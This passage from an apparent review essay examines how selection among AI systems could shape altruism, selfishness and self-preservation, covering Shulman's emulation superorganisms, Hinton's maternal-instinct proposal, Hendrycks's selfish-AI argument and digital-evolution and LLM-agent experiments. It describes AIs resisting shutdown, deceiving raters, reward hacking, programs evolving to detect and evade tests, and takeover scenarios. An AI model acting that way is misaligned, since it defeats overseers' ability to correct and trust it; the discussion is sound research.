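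The formula breaks down when everyone is identical, because Q and Q̄ are then both 1 and the result is zero divided by zero. This reflects a real puzzle about whether copies gain by helping each other. If 100 machines each run a copy of the same program, one copy might give up a machine it would have gained so that another copy gains three. The total number of machines is fixed, so the two extra copies displace two others, and the same program still occupies all 100 machines. Helping has given the program no competitive advantage, even though its copies are as closely related as possible.

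The mathematician Peter Taylor modelled a version of this problem in 1992. Animals that stay near their birthplace tend to have relatives as neighbours, which should favour altruism, but those relatives also compete with each other for food and space. In Taylor's model, the two effects cancelled exactly. *Kin Selection in the RNA World* applies this reasoning to replicating molecules. If the molecules barely move, the extra copies they produce by cooperating compete with their relatives, but if they cooperate inside small droplets that later divide and mix, the extra copies can displace unrelated molecules elsewhere.

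The example can also include the scale of competition. Suppose a helpful act removes c copies of a program and adds b, and a fraction m of the copies displaced as a result belong to rival programs. The act then gains the program m(b − c) places. With c = 1 and b = 3, the program gains nothing if all its competitors are copies of itself, half a place if a quarter are rivals, and two places if all are rivals. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* uses a similar calculation for animals, in which a competitor comes from a different group with probability m and is then unrelated to the helper.

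Two copies of a model in the same data centre may compete for processors, while the company that runs them competes with other companies for customers. Cooperation between the copies could increase the model's share of the market, but not its share of the data centre if nothing else runs there.

### Relatedness between a model and its redesigned successor

Animals inherit genes by a fairly regular process, so a family tree is a good guide to relatedness. Lineage is a less reliable guide for AI, because a designer can keep one feature of a model, remove another and copy a third from a competitor. *Sperm Sociality* points out that relatedness should be measured at the genes that cause the behaviour in question, and that average similarity across the genome is only a proxy. For AI, r should therefore depend on whether the successor inherits the particular disposition to help, rather than on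 the percentage of weights or architecture the two models share.

Suppose 60 per cent of the models competing for some resource tend to help their relatives. If a successor has a 90 per cent chance of inheriting this tendency, a model that has it is related to that successor by (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. If developers try to train the tendency out and the chance falls to 50 per cent, relatedness is −0.25, and helping the successor would make the tendency rarer. A rival company's model could have a positive relatedness if its developers had copied the same training method.

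These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because we would need to know which traits vary, how reliably successors inherit them and which systems compete. But they show that we cannot tell whether selection will favour altruism between two models just because one is called the parent of the other. A line of models could keep a company's brand and much of its code while r fell to zero for a particular behaviour.

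### Reciprocity and green beards

Altruism can also evolve between unrelated individuals. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that an animal may help another because the other will help it later. Both benefit over a lifetime, so this is strictly delayed mutual benefit. It usually requires individuals to meet repeatedly and to recognise those who failed to return a favour. Okasha (2013), in *Notes to Biological Altruism*, adds that recognition may be unnecessary if each individual interacts with only one or a few others during its life, since a cheat then can't easily find a new victim.

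Reciprocity could therefore protect an old AI model that still had something to trade. It might do some tasks more cheaply than its successor, or hold data that the successor needed. The exchange would end once the successor could do everything the old model did for less money. After that, the old model's past contributions would protect it only if the successor benefited from a reputation for repaying debts. For example, other systems might refuse to cooperate with one that had abandoned its former partners.

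The green-beard effect, named after an imaginary example that Dawkins made famous, doesn't depend on family ties or on help being returned. A green-beard gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help anyone else who has the label. Such genes seem to be rare in nature, partly because a mutant that had the beard but didn't help would still receive help from others. When individuals use tags to recognize relatives, those with common tags meet more potential helpers, so a common tag tends to spread until everyone has it and it no longer distinguishes relatives from strangers. This problem, known as Crozier's paradox, can disappear in models where individuals have several social encounters.

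Software might imitate a green beard more easily than an animal could. One program could inspect another's code, or check a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge, before cooperating. An obsolete ancestor with the right signature would qualify for help. Selection would favor that help only if the ancestor were still producing copies, but a simple rule such as "help anything with this signature" would not exclude ancestors that had stopped. The rule could last for a long time if helping those ancestors used few resources or happened rarely. Of the mechanisms that biologists have proposed, this is perhaps the likeliest to accidentally benefit an ancestor that can offer nothing in return.

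### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the most detailed argument about altruism between copied minds. It concerns whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. Shulman predicts that selection would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman's 2010 talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* applies the same argument to intelligent programs in general.

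An owner can save an emulation at its most alert and copy it whenever there is a short job to do. The copy finishes the job before it gets tired, and the owner then deletes it and gives its hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman estimates that this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Owners could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best learners as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. Both procedures require enormous numbers of deletions. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion, while members of a superorganism would accept it.

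Under competition, this difference affects how many copies each lineage makes. Because emulations are cheap to copy, owners make more of them until an emulation's wage just covers the cost of running it. Suppose that wage is £100, and a superorganism gets 10 per cent more work from the same hardware. It earns £110 for each machine and can offer £105 in rent, which ordinary emulations cannot afford. A modest advantage can therefore let one lineage take over the market. Governments might forbid the practice, but Shulman thinks countries that allowed it could grow so much faster that others would have to follow or lose their influence.

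The argument also depends on emulations accepting deletion. Some people already believe that a person survives as long as their psychology continues. On this view, being deleted and replaced by last night's copy would be no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other emulations might see themselves as dying for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another, because they would do best as a group that way.

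Shulman's groups are less vulnerable than most to selfish members. Exact copies have no heritable differences, so at first no selfish variant exists to exploit the others. Copies diverge as they gain experience, but the group deletes them after a short time and returns to the saved version. Hamilton's rule also allows for extreme sacrifice here, since relatedness (r) between copies is close to 1 and the group competes with outsiders. A worker that gives up its hardware to a fresher copy is helping a very close relative, much as a sterile bee helps its kin.

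The workers that such a group deletes are later states of the emulation, and the saved version it keeps as a template is an earlier one. That version may persist for a long time, both as stored information and in a constant stream of running copies. But the group keeps it because it does good work. Once an experiment produces a better template, the superorganism has no further economic use for the old one, and the old one's own values would lead it to agree.

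Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that successful organisms and firms tend to share values closely within one brain or team, but much less across a species or nation. Coordination doesn't always require shared values, and it can be poor even when values are perfectly shared. A mind's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of it, so as copies adapt to different work, their values may change too, in ways that are hard to detect.

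Hanson objects that frequent deletion throws away what the copies have learned. If one copy becomes a good surgeon and another a good lawyer, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind with both skills. A group that keeps returning to one saved version would have to use a generalist worse at surgery than the surgeon and worse at law than the lawyer. Superorganisms might keep a separate template for each job, but they would then contain several diverging minds, whose values would be harder to keep the same.

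Hanson also thought that contracts could provide most of the same benefits. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start life with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Selection would favour emulations that accepted such terms peacefully, but they would not need to be devoted to the group. Hanson conceded that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of a single highly trained emulation, and that these copies would find it slightly easier to cooperate. He later called all the copies descended from one original person a "clan". A clan can share a reputation and look after its members without becoming a single organism.

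Another difficulty, raised in a comment below Hanson's post, is that two emulations could have identical values and still be enemies if each values its own survival most. Copies of the same person therefore won't necessarily care about each other. Shulman's argument requires emulations to value the group more than the individual, and it also requires that these values not make them worse at their work.

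An obsolete emulation has little security on either side of this argument. In a superorganism, it consents to the group deleting it, and under Hanson's contracts, it stops running when its money runs out. But both outcomes depend on intense competition. If emulations had large savings, or if a government guaranteed each one enough hardware to live on, old versions could continue without being the most productive. Shulman himself suggests that a sufficiently powerful global authority could control this competition.

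### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed a kind of altruism that would protect humans. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that intelligent AI agents will soon adopt two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects people to fail if they try to dominate systems much smarter than themselves, and he said that AI will replace them if it doesn't act as a parent to them. He wants developers to give AI systems something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

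In a later interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton said that evolution did a huge amount of work to give babies this control. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it. He thinks people could build AI systems to care more about humans than about themselves, as evolution built mothers to care about their babies. Such a system could rewrite its own code, but it would not want to remove its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their instincts because their babies would suffer.

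Mammals have these instincts because mothers who fed and protected their young left more surviving offspring, who inherited the same tendencies. A mother responds to her baby's cries because her genes can reach later generations only through her young. Humans are, in the wider sense, the ancestors of AI systems rather than their offspring, so Hinton's proposal would require care to go from descendant to predecessor, which selection usually favours less. People also don't reproduce an AI's weights or design by having children, so caring for people wouldn't spread an AI's traits the way caring for a baby spreads its mother's genes.

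Maternal care in nature is also less generous than the care Hinton wants. He told his interviewer that mothers want the best for their children, whatever the children's abilities. Many do, but selection has favoured care that varies with the burden on the mother and the child's prospects. A young mother often has a higher reproductive value than her newborn, which carries only half her genes, so dying to save it would usually leave fewer copies of her genes. Under Hamilton's rule, selection does not generally produce mothers who care more about each baby than about themselves. An AI that cared more about each person than about itself would need a stronger disposition to care than the maternal one it was modelled on.

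Something other than reproduction would have to cause this care. Developers could train systems to care and copy only those that did, as farmers breed from gentle animals. That might work as long as people controlled the copying. In the mathematical model in Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI lineage gains no advantage over its competitors by providing general benefits to humanity. Accurately targeted human rewards can give it an advantage, under a condition similar to Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms behind biological altruism would extend from AI systems to humans.

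Hinton's point about rewriting code concerns what a caring agent would choose, not what selection would favour. An agent that cared about people would plausibly try to keep caring about them. But Hinton said only that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct. If the few that lost it could copy themselves faster, the whole population might change even if no caring system ever decided to stop caring. Hinton recognises part of this problem and suggests that other AI mothers would have to restrain a rogue one. Their success would depend on how quickly rogue systems appeared and how powerful those systems were.

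The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the proposal the wrong way to frame the problem, because people should not give up their dignity and agency, Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, would rather build cooperative relationships between humans and AI. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on body chemistry and particular brain mechanisms, according to TechCentral.ie. This is a good reason not to expect maternal feelings to appear in software on their own, but it doesn't rule out a program that protects people as reliably as a mother protects her child.

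*Thoughts on Hinton* rejects the argument's premise that machines which want to take control are near. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses Hinton's roles and makes humans the parents. It recommends controlling early AI systems closely and then gradually giving them more independence, as parents do with a growing child. This fits the order of descent better than Hinton's arrangement, but it leaves people relying on the mature AI's goodwill, and selection favors care for parents less strongly than care for children.

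Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was more sympathetic. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he considered the idea a simplified version of his own plan to build AI systems that can only pursue fixed objectives within fixed limits. These could include empathy, obedience to humans and simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun also noted that humans and many other animals will care for helpless or cute creatures of other species, so parental instincts can extend beyond the relatives that caused them to evolve. However, this spillover persists in animals in which selection still maintains parental care. An AI would have no offspring of that kind, so someone would have to give it a similar reason to care.

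Nobody has yet shown how to build such an instinct into a highly capable system. Hinton called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" in a talk that BetaKit covered in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (October 2026) still described it as theoretical.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tries to formalise the proposal in a very small simulated world. Here the child is the AI that must learn to care, and another network acts as its mother during training. People sometimes ask for water, and the child must bring it within two steps, although it earns rewards for doing its own task instead. If the water is poisoned, the child must replace it first. Balogh proves that if neither a network's goal nor the information it receives depends on what happens to other people,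 it will learn exactly the same behaviour whatever counts as harm to them, so concern for others has to come from outside the network's own objective.

Balogh supplies it with a fixed definition of harm, a learned score for how acceptable each action is, and a veto. If any available action scores ½ or more, the child can choose only from those that do. A simpler design would multiply the child's own reward by the score, but a large enough reward would then outweigh any harm. For example, an action with a score of 0.2 and a reward of 100 would come out at 20 and beat a harmless action with a score of 1 and a reward of 10. The veto would rule out the first action however large its reward.

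In tests that combined water with spoken replies, networks with this protection completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The guarantee holds after the mother network is gone and while the child continues to learn, as long as the veto and the rules for updating the network remain protected. Balogh does not establish in general whether the child would choose to keep them. The experiments tested whether care can survive further learning, but not whether it would survive natural selection, because protected networks did not compete with unprotected ones for resources.

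## The argument that competition will make AI selfish

Competition is one of the main reasons to doubt that a caring AI would last. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that companies and armed forces will compete to deploy the most effective AI agents, and that the agents that spread furthest will probably be selfish.

The argument rests on four claims. First, AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Second, competition makes people give up safety measures that would otherwise limit selection. Third, selection tends to favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread their own information, often at others' expense. Fourth, the mechanisms that make many animals and people unselfish would not lead AI systems to treat humans well. If these claims are right, building some altruistic AI systems won't be enough, because less altruistic rivals will outcompete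 them.

### Whether AI development meets the conditions for selection

Hendrycks expects many different AI agents rather than a single dominant one, because a company, an army and a private user want different things from an assistant. Later agents would inherit features from earlier ones, and agents that were more accurate, more efficient or harder to get rid of would spread further. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) similarly conclude that agents built on large language models (LLMs) meet the conditions for evolution, since users and companies will favour the agents that do their tasks best.

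But these conditions are easy to meet, and populations that meet them can develop in very different ways. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Browsers vary, inherit features from earlier versions and spread at different rates, and this process gave users tabs, video and pop-up blockers.

Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average amount of a trait changes between generations. In its usual form, it is

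Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors. The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The E(wΔz) term measures how successors differ from their predecessors, including any changes developers make on purpose.

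Suppose that half of all agents deceive their customers, and that deceptive agents leave 1.1 successors each while honest agents leave 1. Selection raises the deceptive share from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If developers also retrain the successors of deceptive agents and make one in ten of them honest, the share instead falls to 47.1 per cent, even though selection still favours deception. Whether natural selection dominates AI development, as Hendrycks thinks it may, therefore depends on how strong selection is compared with retraining.

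Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short once AI systems edit their own code, so that millions or billions could pass in a human lifetime. People would then have little time to correct each one. Such short generations are more plausible for agents that differ only in their prompts or in a small program than for large models, which take months to train.

### Competition and human safety choices

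Hendrycks describes a company that uses AI to write advertisements. Employees check its work at first, but after a year without serious mistakes they stop checking and ask it to plan whole campaigns. Later, companies give AI agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire people. Each step saves money, so companies that refuse fall behind. If AI agents also develop new AI, people lose influence over how the next generation behaves.

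Agents with looser rules can have an advantage in this setting. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns £10,000 and carries a 5 per cent chance of a £100,000 fine. The expected fine is £5,000, so an agent that weighs profits against fines takes the shortcut and ends up, on average, £5,000 ahead of an agent that always obeys the law. If the chance of a fine rises to 20 per cent, the expected fine is £20,000, so the calculating agent obeys the law too and the two earn the same. Enforcement can therefore remove the calculating agent's advantage, but the law-abiding agent does better only if customers, insurers or regulators can tell the two apart and prefer it.

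Hendrycks cites the move from hand-written programs to deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, as historical evidence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Language models learned from text on the internet, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks blames this loss of control on the competition to build the most impressive models.

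However, a monopoly would also have had good reason to adopt deep learning, which solved problems that hand-written rules couldn't. Deep Blue was safe partly because it could only play chess. The history shows that more capable systems have been harder to understand, but it doesn't show how much competition contributed. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some commercial reasons to make AI safer, though he thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. He also accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle. This part of the argument therefore rests on claims about markets and laws, which people can change.

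### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks uses lions to show how selection can favour violence. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so a male that kills another male's cubs can father his own sooner. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon disappear. By one estimate, infanticide causes a quarter of cub deaths.

Similar pressures could act on AI. An AI might spread because it is useful or because it only appears to be. If human raters reward the answers they believe are true, a system can do well by telling them what they already think. An AI could also spread by being difficult to remove. A company that has to cut one of two AI systems will probably keep the one its daily operations depend on, even if the other works better.

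Training can already reward behaviour nobody wanted. In one boat-racing game, designers gave an AI agent points for hitting targets along the course, hoping this would make it finish quickly. Instead, it went round in circles hitting the same three targets. It scored more points than agents that followed the course, even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that selection among AI systems does not by itself make them selfish or dangerous. The result depends on what the selection rewards and who controls reproduction. Nobody decides which wild lions breed, but a keeper could refuse to breed from males that killed cubs, which might make infanticide rarer.

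The word "selfish" also has two meanings in this argument. If it covers everything that helps a system spread, selection favours selfishness by definition, but then a translation program that spreads because it translates well is as selfish as a fraudulent one. If "selfish" means only spreading at others' expense, we need evidence that harmful ways of spreading will work better than useful ones. Usefulness comes first on Hendrycks's list of traits that could help an AI spread. Harmful traits are most likely to succeed where people can't see the harm in time or can't act on it, as when raters reward false answers they can't check.

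### Whether natural altruism would cover humans

Hendrycks also considers whether altruism towards humans might evolve anyway. One possible route is reciprocity, which leads vampire bats to share blood with hungry members of their group. He expects AIs to reciprocate with humans only while we have something to offer. If we had nothing to offer, he suggests, AIs might cooperate with us as rarely as we do with ravens.

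Hendrycks considers kin selection even less promising, since humans are more closely related to cows than to AI. He reverses Hamilton's rule, writing that the cost-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness when it must be smaller. His conclusion still holds, because if relatedness is close to zero, the cost would have to be very small relative to the benefit. But overall similarity matters little if people reward helpful systems by making more copies of them.

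Hendrycks thinks competition between groups would favour those made up entirely of AI systems once humans added nothing to a group's success. This competition could even make AI systems more hostile to humans, just as chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop but attack outsiders.

A highly intelligent AI might instead work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. For example, an AI that aimed to maximise total pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AI. Even if the three assumptions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 34 per cent.

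The comparison with ravens overlooks the fact that people own the data centres AI systems run on and decide which systems to copy, whereas ravens don't own our farms. A landlord can charge rent to a much cleverer tenant. People could therefore have something to offer even if AI did every job better, as long as they could enforce their ownership. Hendrycks expects capable AI agents to weaken that control by making themselves hard to switch off and persuading people to give them more freedom.

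Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, internal constraints similar to a conscience, and institutions than for natural altruism. He recommends combining measures because each has weaknesses. To show how incentives can go wrong, he tells a story about Paris in 1908, where people rewarded a dog with a steak for saving a child from the Seine. The dog then began pushing other children into the river and rescuing them.

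### Self-preservation, harm and displacement

Discussions of selfish AI often combine the predictions that AI will preserve itself, harm others, and displace humans. Each could happen without the other two. A bank may keep an old payroll program for decades because replacing it would be risky. The program does nothing to preserve itself, and it harms nobody. A program that empties people's bank accounts and then deletes itself does harm without preserving itself. Electronic calculators displaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but they do nothing to prevent people from switching them off.

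Harm doesn't require great intelligence either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. Evolving AI could therefore be dangerous well before it matches human abilities.

AI could also displace humans without a drive to survive, so evidence that it lacks one would not show that humans will remain in charge. The 2026 article *Instrumental succession*, on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, warns against assuming that advanced AI will behave much like living things, because natural selection shaped human goals around reproduction, whereas AI systems are engineered. People could still hand over one decision after another because machines make them more cheaply.

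These differences also affect what happens to older models. If selection favoured systems that were hard to switch off, some old models would keep running after better ones were available. If it mainly favoured cheap and capable systems, companies would replace old models quickly.

Selection favouring these outcomes would not make them good. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and that this is okay. Hendrycks replies that evolution also produces arms races, which waste resources and cause suffering, and that AI systems might end up in permanent conflict with one another.

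### Evolvable AI: breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a related warning in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. They see AI moving towards open-ended evolution in several areas of current research, including evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that set their own rewards or deploy themselves.

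Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens, for example if agents copied themselves from one computer to another without permission. The researchers expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, because selfish replication has produced these even in very simple systems.

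Breeding could also go wrong. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as meat or wool, which don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and avoid their control. Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which limits how well people can test for rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, testers who try 10,000 tasks have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

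According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a drug kills all but one of a million bacteria, and the survivor has a heritable resistance, nearly all its descendants will be resistant. Selection for escape requires variants that already differ in their ability to escape and that can reproduce once they do. A company that trains a few large models a year produces much less variation than bacteria, which exist in enormous numbers and mutate constantly. Millions of agents with different prompts and tools would produce more variation than those few models.

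An AI could pass on what it has learned, and it could also find and incorporate code it needs. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares incorporating code to bacteria borrowing genes. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions adapters (small additions to a model) and model merging. A useful module could therefore spread between unrelated lineages and outlast the system it came from. That system would then persist through an inherited trait, but not as a running agent.

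Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a major evolutionary transition, a change in the kinds of units that evolve, like the origin of many-celled organisms. Szathmáry warns that AI might then replace humans, or at least dominate them. One reason is that humans and AI share resources, so the researchers expect an efficient self-replicating system to sooner or later divert some that humans need to survive. Grass and bacteria also replicate efficiently and use resources that humans need, but competitors, predators and shortages limit their growth. A self-replicating AI would be an existential threat only if nothing similar limited it.

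They want regulators to restrict replication, treat variants of models as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Above all, they want reproduction to remain under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete". This would be very difficult, since anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights. Regulators would also need to know when a system had become evolvable enough to require such control. Rana and Singh object that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to apply without measurable thresholds. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest.

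### Parasites and evasion in digital evolution

Computer experiments in the 1990s provided some of the best-known evidence that simple replicators can evolve to cheat. The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory contained short programs that copied themselves. Random mutations altered the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mainly the oldest. Ray did not reward the programs for any task, because he thought freely evolving creatures would discover "means of mutual exploitation" that people would never think of.

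The first program in Tierra was 80 instructions long. A parasite with only 45 instructions soon evolved. It had lost the code for copying itself and used its neighbours' code instead. Because it was shorter, it could make copies faster. Resistant hosts evolved in response, followed by programs that took over the parasites' processing time.

Tierra shows that parasitism can evolve in programs that have no intelligence or intentions. The first replicator doesn't have to be designed either. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) cites an experiment in which self-copying programs emerged from random instructions. But copying was the only way to succeed in Tierra, and nobody removed the parasites. The parasites also couldn't reproduce without host programs that had kept the ancestor's ability to copy.

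In Avida, a later system, the experimenters did set tasks. Programs that performed certain logical operations received more processing time, so they could reproduce faster. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once tried to prevent his programs from getting faster at copying themselves. The software tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

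The programs got faster anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. He then made the test inputs resemble those in the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance. Ofria finally solved the problem by comparing each program's speed in the main environment with its ancestors' speed and deleting any program that was faster.

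This experiment is close to the breeder scenario because the experimenter controlled reproduction, and it supports the claim that imperfect control can select for evasion. The programs did not know about the test or intend to deceive anyone. But Ofria regained control by measuring the programs where they actually reproduced. Doing this with AI agents would be much harder if they could hide their copies from the people monitoring them.

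### Competition between language-model agents

In an evolutionary experiment on language models, Vallinder and Hughes tested whether groups of agents would learn to cooperate. They used three models from 2024, all now well behind the most capable systems. Twelve agents played a game in which each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. The whole group could become richer if every agent gave, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping its units.

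Agents never met the same partner twice, so they couldn't expect a partner to return a favour. But donors could see how their partners had treated others. In a standard model, a rule of giving only to agents with a good enough reputation can resist free riders if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing the partner's reputation, b is the benefit to the partner and c is the cost to the donor. Since b was twice c, donors would need to know their partner's reputation more than half the time.

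After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents replaced the others after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and ended up much richer than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those on GPT-4o. When the researchers allowed agents to pay to punish others, Claude's scores rose further but the other models' did not. The GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

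Vallinder and Hughes instructed every agent to maximise its own resources and told it that only the best half would survive, yet some populations became more cooperative. This makes it harder to argue that competition always favours selfish behaviour. But agents that cooperate with one another may not treat humans well, and Vallinder and Hughes note that such agents could collude against us. The experiment also had no comparison group without selection, so the changes may partly reflect how each model tends to rewrite strategies.

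*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added such a comparison. Each population had 20 agents and ran for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, they solved an arithmetic problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The software removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To create a replacement, the model wrote a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

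One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token, a short piece of text, that an agent produced. In a neutral condition without payments, the software removed two random agents each round and chose the parents of their replacements at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round | Founding lineages left out of 20 | Share of final agents in the largest lineage |
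|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The payments explain why the two markets diverged. With fines, an agent had to get 80 per cent of its answers right to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37 per cent, it would lose 215 units a round on average and go bankrupt after about five rounds. With a charge for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, however bad its answers were. At the final average of 160 tokens, an agent would still lose 60 units a round, so the populations may not have finished adapting.

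Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model does long calculations better when it writes out its working, which uses more tokens, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. Across all conditions, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.82). Late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the market with fines told agents to work step by step and check their calculations.

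Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, which had no selection, perhaps because the model tended to write more elaborate prompts when it varied them. This rise was not statistically significant, but it could account for part of the improvement in the market with fines. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. In the market that charged for tokens, both accuracy and token use were significantly lower. Token use in the market with fines did not differ significantly from the neutral result, so Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute the higher use there to selection.

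Chance alone eliminated two-thirds of the founding lineages in the neutral condition, where no prompt had an advantage. Selection in the two markets removed lineages faster than chance alone would have. The market that charged for tokens replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition, about two per round, but left only 1.3 founding lineages on average. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. The market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round and still lost more lineages than the neutral condition did.

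The experiment does not show that selfish goals arise. The agents did not know about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, received no feedback and had no memory, so could not have planned to survive. Pilgrim and colleagues say that agents that save tokens by giving useless answers resemble Hendrycks's selfish AI, but none of them was pursuing its own interest. The same process produced much more accurate agents when the market fined mistakes, which supports Boudry's view that the outcome depends on what selection rewards.

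Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a study by Ying and colleagues (2026), whose results are closer to the kind of harm Hendrycks predicts. Agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the outcomes. They developed ways of misrepresenting their abilities, which won them more contracts. But each agent changed its own behaviour, so this was not selection between lineages.

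The arithmetic market was also much simpler than a real one. The agents could not trade or communicate, and the software did all the copying. Customers who checked the agents' answers would probably have stopped paying for agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. The lineages that died out were lineages of prompts, and all ran on a single model whose weights did not change.

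## Natural selection or breeding: how Darwinian AI development is

In the arithmetic market, the experimenters set the cost of each wrong answer or token, so the prompts evolved under rules written by people. Farm animals also evolve under human control, unlike bacteria in a pond. All three populations can meet Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify where variation comes from or who decides which individuals reproduce.

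The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that evolution is Darwinian by degree, so some populations are clear, or paradigmatic, examples and others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich apply this framework to AI in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) and argue that Hendrycks's prediction of selfish systems doesn't follow from the minimal conditions for natural selection alone.

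### Darwinian by degree

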